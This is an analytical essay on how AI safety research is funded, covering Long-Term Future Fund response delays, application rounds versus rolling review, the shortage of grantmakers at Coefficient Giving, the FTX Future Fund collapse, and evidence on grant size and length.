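*Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* reported that the fund had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met its standard, because it didn't know how much money it would have. A reader asked whether the fund had told the applicants. Another reader replied that they had applied at the end of April and emailed twice in four months without hearing back. The fund apologised for the delay and for missing the emails.

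The LTFF's sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, had similar problems. A psychotherapist who wanted to offer free therapy applied to it on 20 October 2023 and asked for an answer by 24 November. He stopped taking new clients to make room for the project. On 30 January, the fund told him it was interested in making a grant on slightly different terms, subject to legal review, which he took as a yes. On 23 February, he learned that the lawyers might still say no. By 8 March, 20 weeks after applying, he had sent 35 emails to three fund managers and still had no decision.

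Several readers replied that nobody should give up income just because a funder has expressed interest. But the psychotherapist felt he couldn't drop clients at short notice, so if he had kept taking new ones, he would have had trouble starting promptly. One reader suggested that applicants ask for a start date several months after approval, as academics often do. This would protect people with clients or classes, but it wouldn't help anyone already living on savings.

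People with bad experiences are more likely to write about them, so these stories can't show how common the delays were. On EA Funds' anonymous feedback form, applicants rated the processing time 4.58 out of 5 on average. But Parikh didn't know what share of applicants had responded, and the most disappointed may not have. Hepburn knew of people who had received LTFF grants but found the process so unpleasant that they never applied again, and some of them left the field. A fund that looks only at its current applicants won't notice that it has lost these people.

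### Did it get faster?

Parikh responded to the psychotherapist's complaint by publishing turnaround times for all of EA Funds' funds:

| Applications received in the last | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14 days | 15 days |
| 60 days | 23 days | 20 days |
| 90 days | 25 days | 20 days |

These figures look much better than 54 days, but a reader pointed out that nobody who applied in the last 30 days can have waited longer than 30 days. The figures also included applications that were still open. If a fund answered nobody and people applied at a steady rate, those who applied in the last 30 days would have waited 15 days on average so far. The first row shows almost exactly that, so it is nearly useless. The third row is more informative, because its average would be 45 days if nobody had received an answer. Parikh checked the open and closed applications separately and found that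 the figures changed by 10 days at most.

He also mentioned that the LTFF had more than 100 applications in its pipeline. In a steady queue, the average wait is the number of applications waiting divided by the number that arrive each week. If 17 people a week were still applying, the average wait would have been about six weeks, well above the 25 days in the table.

The reader suggested it would be better to count only applications at least three months old, report how many still had no answer, and show how long the slowest 20% and 5% had waited. This would have revealed the problem that Hepburn and the psychotherapist had, which is easy to miss in an average.

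Parikh agreed that the LTFF should be quicker, but thought critics were too hard on it, since he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, SFF and Longview. Someone with charity fundraising experience guessed that a two-month response was faster than 80% of institutional funders. But the LTFF's website had promised an answer within eight weeks, and typically within four, and people had made plans based on that. EA Funds has at least learned to word its promises more carefully, and its Transformative AI Fund has warned applicants that responses will be slower in the first few months.

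### Rounds or rolling applications?

Hepburn wanted the LTFF to go back to rounds. Under his proposal, the fund would accept applications and donations for 90 days, then close both, so that its budget and list of projects were fixed. It would announce a decision date that was "embarrassingly achievable". Applicants would not have to wait in case more money or a better applicant arrived. Afterwards, the fund would publish how much applicants had requested and how much it had granted, and applicants rejected for lack of money might help to raise more.

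One supporter added that a deadline makes people finish their applications, and that with rounds, rejected applicants know when they can try again. It's also easier to accept a rejection after seeing which projects won in the same round. Under rolling applications, a similar project may have received money a year earlier only because the standard was lower then.

The main objection, from the LTFF's side, was that a significant share of its most valuable grants needed very quick decisions, and that some applications took far longer to evaluate than others. With a single decision date, people with simple applications would wait needlessly, while the fund would have to reject promising projects that it couldn't investigate in time. Bergal also thought that rolling applications had increased the fund's impact quite a lot, because they brought in projects that other funders never saw.

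Rounds are usually slower on average. With a schedule like Foresight Institute's, which has four deadlines a year and decisions eight weeks later, people who apply at random times wait an average of about 14 and a half weeks, three and a half times the LTFF's median. But applicants who know the dates can keep working and apply just before a deadline, so fewer of them spend the weeks before it wondering about the outcome.

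Rounds don't reduce the total work either. With three rounds a year, the LTFF's 878 applications would have come in batches of almost 300. At an hour and a half per application, five managers would each have needed about 88 hours per round, or more than two full working weeks. A researcher might still find it easier to set aside two weeks three times a year than five hours every week.

The LTFF returned to rounds in early 2025, and the first one closed on 15 February. In a reminder the day before, a fund manager encouraged people to send in a quick application within 24 hours. The manager wasn't sure when the next round would be but thought it would probably be in the following quarter. Applicants therefore couldn't plan for the next deadline, although letting them plan was much of the point of having rounds.

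Other funders' rounds have been late too. SFF once took about five months to decide on an application from Manifund, which had asked for up to $1.2 million and received $90,000. SFF had taken two to three months in earlier years, and Manifund attributed the delay to changes in SFF's procedures. Lightspeed Grants' decisions also took longer than Hepburn expected, although Oliver Habryka replied that they were at most a week or two late. Hepburn still preferred Lightspeed to the LTFF because Lightspeed kept applicants informed.

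Hepburn eventually concluded that one fund shouldn't try to serve everybody. He would start a fund with rounds and accept that it couldn't help people who needed money immediately. SFF and Lightcone Commons instead add speculation grants to their rounds, which seems better for applicants as long as the people with the budgets have time to look at applications.

### Are there too few grantmakers?

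By 2026, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, had the same problem as the LTFF on a much larger scale. In May, Luke Muehlhauser, one of its managing directors, wrote that people who could find and check projects were now scarcer than money. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. He said that if he hired one person fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

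Julian Hazell wrote *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) just after leaving Coefficient Giving. While there, he regularly saw proposals that might have deserved money get rejected or sit in the queue because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Coefficient Giving's AI safety programme staff had roughly doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, but he thought the available money was growing quite a bit faster. In a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes, he put the number of people who investigate and recommend AI safety grants worldwide at only 30 to 60 full-time equivalents.

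This shortage lengthened the wait for people with unsolicited ideas and also removed one way for them to apply. Coefficient Giving closed its call for AI governance projects in January because it wanted staff to spend more time looking for important gaps themselves, according to *Request for Proposals*. The call had been fairly quick on paper. Applicants filled in a one-hour form, and most could expect a reply within a week. Those who then sent a full proposal could expect a response within three more weeks.

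The staff moved to what funders call active grantmaking, which means deciding what kind of organisation the field needs, finding someone who could run it and persuading that person to take the money. According to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a recruitment notice from Coefficient Giving, this takes much more staff time than judging applications and renewals. But waiting for better applications wouldn't help, because the notice also reports that nobody sends in promising ones for most of the work that funders want, such as software to stop people from stealing AI models.

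Small applications lose out because they move less money per hour of a grantmaker's time. If a Coefficient Giving grantmaker directs $30 million in 1,800 working hours, that is about $16,700 an hour. Five LTFF managers working five hours a week would have spent 1,300 hours a year giving away $9.1 million, or $7,000 an hour. For an hour spent on LTFF-sized grants to do as much good, each dollar would have to do about 2.4 times as much good as one of Coefficient Giving's, or about eight times as much if the Coefficient Giving grantmaker directs $100 million.

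### Doubts about the shortage

Many readers of Coefficient Giving's announcement weren't convinced. Scott Alexander, who has worked as a temporary evaluator for SFF, named five organisations he thought could each use another $10 million. SFF's evaluators look into projects for a month or two and then move millions of dollars, mostly because an organisation seems good and needs money. Alexander asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if this works, and whether SFF should stop if it doesn't.

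Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may lack money because it wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving, because its next project is not as good as other uses of the money, or because its application is in the queue. He also had private information about a few of SFF's choices that made him less keen on them. His main point was that new staff would mostly develop strategy and look for founders, whereas SFF, as far as he knew, did almost none of this.

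This answers Alexander only if active grantmaking works well. Another reader thought that Coefficient Giving had plenty of money but too few strong applicants, and wanted evidence that its staff could create good organisations before agreeing that it needed more staff. Hazell's evidence is hard to check because he says many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to discuss.

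One critic tried to measure the shortage of grantmakers by dividing the number of people working on AI safety, about 1,400, by 50 grantmakers, which gives 28 people per grantmaker. That doesn't sound like too many, especially since many of them work for companies or governments and don't need grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker thought that 1,400 was too low and that the relevant group was people who could work on AI safety if they had funding. The critic was unconvinced, because almost anybody could belong to that group.

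Readers were angriest about the hiring. Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline because too few people had applied, but according to an email that a rejected applicant later posted, it received more than 1,500 applications. Several readers asked why it didn't hire the next-best candidates. Muehlhauser replied that managers' time was also scarce, and that the team often finished a round with too few people above its standard.

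Whether a weaker candidate is worth hiring depends partly on how much value is lost by waiting. Suppose this person would choose grants that are 20% less valuable, but $30 million would otherwise go unspent for a year. If waiting also makes the money 20% less valuable, hiring the person gains nothing. If next year's staff will be too busy to spend the money well, or if AI is advancing so quickly that a year's delay halves its value, the weaker candidate is clearly better than nobody. Muehlhauser stresses how quickly AI is changing, so his argument seems to support a lower hiring standard than the one he defends.

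Another option is to check each grant less thoroughly. One reader asked why Coefficient Giving didn't do this instead of hiring, and was told that the field's funders already seemed less rigorous than a year earlier. Less checking would probably speed up large grants more than small ones. As another reader pointed out, the legal and administrative work depends mainly on the number of grants, not their size. If a small fund spends an hour and a half judging each application, halving that saves 45 minutes but doesn't reduce the paperwork.

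### Full-time staff or part-time practitioners?

Full-time evaluators are easier to rely on because they have managers, can answer emails during working hours, and don't have to choose between an applicant's deadline and their own research. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives an example from Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving, who helped fund two researchers leaving a major AI company to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thinks they probably wouldn't have started it if the response had been slower. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

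One full-time person can also replace several part-time ones. Hazell spent about a third of his time on other work, such as writing memos and advising organisations. That leaves around 27 hours of a 40-hour week for grants, slightly more than five LTFF managers would provide at five hours each. Applications also wait for fewer people, though the fund loses the variety of five people's opinions.

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh argued for part-time practitioners partly because he doubted that full-time grantmakers develop deep views about the field. He argued that without such views, they find it hard to back a promising idea that most people overlook or look down on. He also argued that they find it harder to change direction, because they have commitments to the people they fund and have to go out of their way to learn what a researcher notices every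 day.

Hazell partly agrees. He advises against grantmaking for people who want to spend six months on one research question, because grantmakers cover many subjects and often have to defer to others. But Alex Lawsen, also of Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that grantmakers can see the inner workings of 10 organisations at once, including problems their leaders wouldn't discuss in public.

Parikh conceded that dedicated staff help greatly with the large numbers of small grants the LTFF specialised in, and with coordinating payments and legal checks. So the disagreement is mostly about who chooses best, and much less about speed. A fund could have full-time staff handle applications and deadlines, and ask practitioners for an opinion only when a project needs one. If practitioners make the decisions themselves, rounds like SFF's probably suit them better, because they can do the work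 in one concentrated period. The LTFF combined part-time managers with rolling applications, which need somebody's attention every week.

The Transformative AI Fund will test the full-time approach. The associate who joins Lowe Lundin will spend more than 80% of their time on grants, according to EA Funds, or at least 32 hours in a 40-hour week. If the fund received as many applications as the LTFF did in its busiest documented year, the associate alone could spend almost two hours on each. If applications then quadrupled, as they did at the LTFF, that would fall to 28 minutes. EA Funds hopes to hire more people if the fund does well, but Bergal and Parikh both found hiring hard when they needed help.

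## Can a research programme live on small grants?

Small grants usually pay for three to twelve months of work. Many research questions take years, so a researcher working on one has to win several grants in a row. Slow decisions matter most to people already living on a grant, because they have no employer to cover the gap if the next one arrives late. They also have nobody to read their drafts or notice that a project has gone wrong unless they find a mentor.

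Suppose a researcher's grant runs from 1 January to 30 June, and the funder takes two months to decide on a renewal. *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023) gives about two months as the LTFF's average in 2023. The researcher has to apply by the end of April to get an answer before the money runs out, or by the end of March if payment takes another month. If she wants two months of funding left to look for a job after a rejection, she has to apply by the end of February.

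| What she needs before the money runs out | Work done when she applies, 3-month grant | 6-month grant | 12-month grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision | 1 month | 4 months | 10 months |
| A decision and payment | None | 3 months | 9 months |
| A decision and two months to find a job | She applies a month before she starts | 2 months | 8 months |

Reading and setting up experiments often take up the first few weeks, so an application at the end of February might describe one month of results. She could wait longer and live on savings. The $40,000 stipend in the earlier example left $26,000 to live on, or about $4,300 a month for six months. Stretching it to eight months to cover a late decision would leave her $3,250 a month.

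Frequent renewals also increase the risk of rejection. If each renewal has an 80% chance of success, which is a guess, a researcher on six-month grants has a 51% chance of getting the three renewals needed to cover two years. With twelve-month grants, only one renewal is needed, so the chance is 80%. Over five years, the chances fall to 13% and 41%. A rejected researcher can try another funder. Good work doesn't guarantee a renewal, because a funder can raise its standard, as the LTFF did several times in 2023, when some people it had funded under the old standard were due to reapply.

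### Living from grant to grant

Early results can be thin even when the work is going well. One researcher, who had worked on communications at an AI safety institute, switched to full-time technical research in January 2026 and at first spent much more time studying than producing new ideas. A funder who judged the first four months by their output would have seen mostly preparation. A few hours of explanation from a mentor gave the researcher about a week's worth of material, but a grant doesn't guarantee that much supervision, which depends on the mentor's spare time. The researcher was still waiting to hear from SFF about funding.

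The founder of a start-up meant to automate safety research gave up in 2026 after about 18 months. The start-up had raised $125,000, as an investment rather than a grant. More than half was spent on computing and contractors, and the founder estimated that the rest would cover two salaries in the San Francisco Bay Area for at most six months. Grant applications could take six months without any contact from the funder, while the founder spent $5,000 a month of personal savings.

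The founder came to think that a grant too small for the work may be worse than none, because it keeps people trying without giving them enough to succeed. But the founder also regretted putting so much time into building a platform before running benchmark tests, and wished the tests had come six to ten months earlier. They took a month and about $30,000 of computing, and produced good results that were easy to show to funders.

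Some independent researchers get more security. *Understanding Trust Project Update* is by a researcher in AI safety and decision theory who obtained funding in 2025 for that year and the next, and had enough money to continue for longer. The project was meant to produce public videos explaining the research, but the researcher disliked editing them and published the first ones late. That kind of delay is manageable with two years of funding, but it could be serious for somebody who has to apply for a renewal after four months.

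*I'm leaving AI alignment* is an older and less happy account. It describes four years of trying to become an alignment researcher, with funding for nine months of that time, between January 2019 and January 2020. The writer didn't blame anyone else, but called funding the main requirement because it made everything else possible.

Where a researcher lives can matter too. JJ Hepburn, who closed AI Safety Support, found in *Uncommon career advice* that people in Berkeley, California, sometimes had very different expectations and experiences of funding from people elsewhere. Many AI safety organisations are in Berkeley, so researchers there may find it easier to meet funders and learn what is delaying a decision.

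Living on short grants suits some people much better than others. In 2022, *Grantees how do you structure your finances and career* asked whether it was compatible with any job security at all, and reported finding surprisingly few answers online. A reader of one grantee's story, who had a stable job and hoped to start a family, found six-month grants scary. The grantee replied that he had chosen the instability himself, after working at a successful start-up. So short grants select partly for people with savings and no children, which has little to do with how good they are at research.

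### Moving on to larger grants

People usually hope that a first grant will lead to a job or more money. In 2023, many people who had finished the MATS programme asked the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) for money to continue the research they had started there. These applications were urgent and better than usual, but they arrived when the LTFF was short of money. Requests to continue research could also be close calls, as was a request for six months' pay in the LTFF's set of fictionalised applications.

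In 2026, a project that grows might get its money roughly like this:

| Stage | Rough amount | Possible funders |
|---|---|---|
| Trying an idea | Up to $20,000 | BlueDot's Rapid Grants, Manifund's regrantors |
| A pilot, or a year's work by one person | $10,000–$150,000 | Transformative AI Fund, Manifund's regrantors, Lightcone Commons |
| A small team | $150,000–$1 million | SFF, AISTOF, Lightcone Commons, Schmidt Sciences |
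| An organisation | $1 million or more | Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences |

The stages overlap, but each has its own conditions. *Funding* (2026), a directory of AI safety funders, lists a Schmidt Sciences programme that offered $300,000 to $1 million for interpretability research. That is about the right size for a small team, but the programme was only open to work on new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in language models. Applications closed in May 2026.

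In 2023, there was a wide gap between the small funds and the largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). An LTFF manager guessed that Open Philanthropy made about as many grants as the LTFF but that its grants were 10 to 20 times larger. The LTFF's average grant in 2022 was about $40,000, so the guess implies an average of $400,000 to $800,000 for Open Philanthropy. One grantmaker estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants also applied to Open Philanthropy. At the time, Open Philanthropy had no open call for technical safety research and only one person working full-time on such grants. Zhang's colleagues said that having a chair who worked at Open Philanthropy helped the LTFF less than people might expect, because Open Philanthropy didn't want to commit to evaluating the good applications that the LTFF couldn't afford.

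Coefficient Giving now has far more money to give, but projects can still struggle to get funding. A researcher and an assistant might together need $250,000 a year for two years, and the $500,000 total is above the usual limit of EA Funds' new fund. A large foundation could easily afford that, but it may want more evidence than a six-month project can produce. The founder of the failed start-up eventually asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million to pay for three engineers or researchers, contractors and computing. Coefficient Giving declined in April 2026, saying the founder didn't have enough research experience.

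A researcher who doesn't want to expand has a different problem. They might do excellent work alone for $100,000 a year, but need the same amount again every year. The Transformative AI Fund could afford this, but it mainly wants to help people start something new, so it is a poor fit for a project in its fourth year. Large funders find small grants inefficient, so it may be easier to raise $1 million for an organisation than another $100,000 for one person. This gives good researchers a reason to become managers. Timaeus followed that path successfully, but not every good researcher would run an organisation well.

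Funders can also close between one grant and the next. The LTFF closed in August 2026, and Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Someone with a six-month LTFF grant from that spring would have to ask for a renewal from new people who might know nothing about the first grant. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says a few LTFF managers plan to keep making grants through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, so some knowledge of earlier grants will survive.

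### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Unlike the LTFF, the FTX Future Fund did not close in an orderly way. It opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, and some of his colleagues. By the end of June, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It gave budgets to more than 100 regrantors, a method Manifund later used.

On 10 November 2022, the FTX Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Anyone who had left a job or hired somebody because of a promised grant had to find the money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy invited affected recipients to apply for funding, but other funders were also working out what they could afford.

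People who had already received their money risked having to return it. Under US law, the administrators of a bankrupt company can try to recover money it gave away in the two years before it failed, if it was insolvent at the time and received nothing of similar value in return. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all of its grants fell within that period. Effective Ventures, then the parent organisation of CEA, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, returned $1.25 million. FTX also sued Lightcone Infrastructure.

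Suing an individual over $30,000 would probably have cost more than it recovered. But recipients couldn't be sure of that in November 2022, and some might already have spent the money on rent. Those with money left had to decide whether to keep spending it on their work, set it aside or give it back.

The collapse also affected people who had never applied to the fund, including those competing for the LTFF's money. Some people worried that researchers who couldn't get independent funding would join AI companies even when that wasn't the best use of their skills.

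More than 100 regrantors all depended on the same company for their funding. Having several funders makes a researcher who lives on small grants safer only if the funders' money comes from different sources. This is still hard to arrange, since Jaan Tallinn is the largest donor to both SFF and Lightcone Commons' first round.

### What happens when grants are larger or longer?

The best evidence on the size and length of grants comes from a survey of university professors. Myers and Tham asked 4,175 professors at about 150 large US institutions to imagine receiving a grant that they could spend on any research. They randomly varied the grant's size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and its length, from two to ten years. The professors picked from a list of five changes the two most important ones that the grant would allow them to make.

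Larger grants made them more likely to expand existing projects and less likely to start something new. The estimates imply that 57% would expand existing projects with a $100,000 grant, compared with 65% with $2 million. The share who would move in a new direction falls from about 36% to 31%. This second result is weaker because the difference could plausibly be due to chance after adjusting for the number of effects tested.

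Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed. About 42% would use a two-year grant to work faster, compared with 33% for a ten-year grant. Grant length had no clear effect on risk-taking overall. But relative to professors without tenure, doubling the length made those with tenure, who have permanent jobs, about seven percentage points more likely to choose riskier projects.

These effects are small. Myers and Tham calculate that a realistic change in a grant, of 15% to 30%, would change the share of professors choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The professors were also predicting their own behaviour, and only about 3% of those invited completed the survey, although Myers and Tham try to correct for the low response rate.

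In another experiment, the professors said how much grant money they would give up for more time to spend the rest. On average, they would give up only about $57,000, or 7% of a typical grant in the experiment, for an extra year. This result doesn't transfer well to people without university posts. A professor whose university pays her salary can spread a grant over more years and still pay the rent. If an independent researcher spreads $40,000 over twelve months instead of six, her monthly pay is halved.

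The finding about tenure is more relevant, but what it implies for independent researchers is unclear. They have even less job security than professors without tenure, so a longer grant might not make them bolder. However, Myers and Tham suspect that professors without tenure care less about a grant's length because their universities will soon evaluate them anyway. An independent researcher's next evaluation is often the grant renewal, so a longer grant would postpone it and might make them bolder. The experiment can't settle this, because even its shortest grant lasted two years.

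*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares the work of two groups of scientists. The first was 73 biologists appointed between 1993 and 1995 by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private research funder. The second was scientists who had won early-career prizes and mostly depended on NIH grants. The prizes were fairly modest, such as $60,000 a year for four years. The analysis gave more weight to prize-winners who resembled the HHMI scientists before their appointment.

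| | HHMI | NIH grant at the time | Six-month small grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually 5 years, typically renewed at least once | 3 to 5 years | 6 months |
| First renewal | Fairly lenient | Unforgiving of failure | Varies by funder |
| If the funder says no | Two more years of funding while the scientist looks for other money | The money stops | The money stops |
| Feedback | Detailed, from leading scientists | Limited | Whatever the researcher can arrange |
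| Main basis for the grant | The person | The project | Often the person |

Judging by the comparison, HHMI's scientists published 39% more papers than they would have without the appointment, and nearly twice as many in the most-cited 1%. They also published about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, and their research subjects changed more. A funder would expect these results if the scientists took more risks.

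For roughly the first three years, though, the two groups did about equally well. HHMI's scientists began to pull ahead only after four or five years. A funder that checked after six months, or even two years, would have seen no benefit.

HHMI chose its scientists partly for their promise, so they might have done better anyway. They also had more money, and they didn't publish more papers per dollar. Nintil's *HHMI and NIH* suggests that the effect may be too large to be true and that the approach probably wouldn't work as well beyond a narrow elite. Azoulay and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to scientists in general.

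The HHMI findings apply even less directly to somebody a year out of university. HHMI's scientists already had laboratories, typically with 10 to 25 people, and long publication lists. The study also can't separate the effect of longer grants from those of better feedback, more freedom and a gentler end to funding. Small AI safety grants often provide the freedom, as when Joseph Bloom's funders let him change subject in the middle of a grant, but they rarely provide the other three.

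### Is six months enough?

The argument for short grants is that nobody knows in advance who will be good at independent research, and a short grant is a cheap way to find out. An LTFF manager wrote in 2023 that for many people the fund narrowly chose to support, the main benefit would come from the chance that they turned out to be surprisingly good, and less from their work on the first grant. People who do well can get a larger grant or a job, and the others have lost only a few months.

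Suppose a fund has $2 million, a year of research costs $100,000 per person and one applicant in five is excellent. The fund could support 10 people for two years, and two of them would be excellent. It could instead support 25 people for six months and then choose five of them to continue for another 18 months. This also costs $2 million, but the fund starts with five excellent researchers instead of two.

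The second plan is better if the fund recognises at least three of the five in time. If it recognises two, the plans are equally good. If early results are useless and it chooses at random, it will keep one of the five on average. So the value of short grants depends on how much a funder can learn from the first four months.

Small grants may be enough for quite a lot of the research that experiments on existing AI models. AI also changes so fast that long plans can go out of date. The founder of the failed start-up found that commercial coding tools soon did much of what the start-up had built, so three years of guaranteed funding might have paid for something nobody needed.

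In four months, a funder would learn much less about a new theory, or about somebody who first needs a year of study. People who know when the funder will judge them may also avoid such work and instead replicate a paper or build a small benchmark, which they can finish in time. When research needs skills that take a year to learn, short project grants also depend on people being able to return easily to their old careers, which may be hard after two years away.

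Funders can vary the length of their grants. The LTFF's grant to the theorist Vanessa Kosoy, for example, lasted two years. A fund could start most people on six months and offer one or two years to those who do well, or whose work obviously needs longer.

It could also copy HHMI's gentler ending on a smaller scale, by promising everyone two more months of pay if it turns down their renewal. The researcher in the first example could then apply at the end of June, with six months of results instead of four, and live on the extra money while she waited. If the fund renewed her grant, those two months would count towards the new one. At the rate of a $40,000 six-month stipend, each rejection would cost the fund about $13,300. If everyone applied for renewal and the fund rejected 30% of them, this would add $4,000, or 10%, to the average cost of a first grant.
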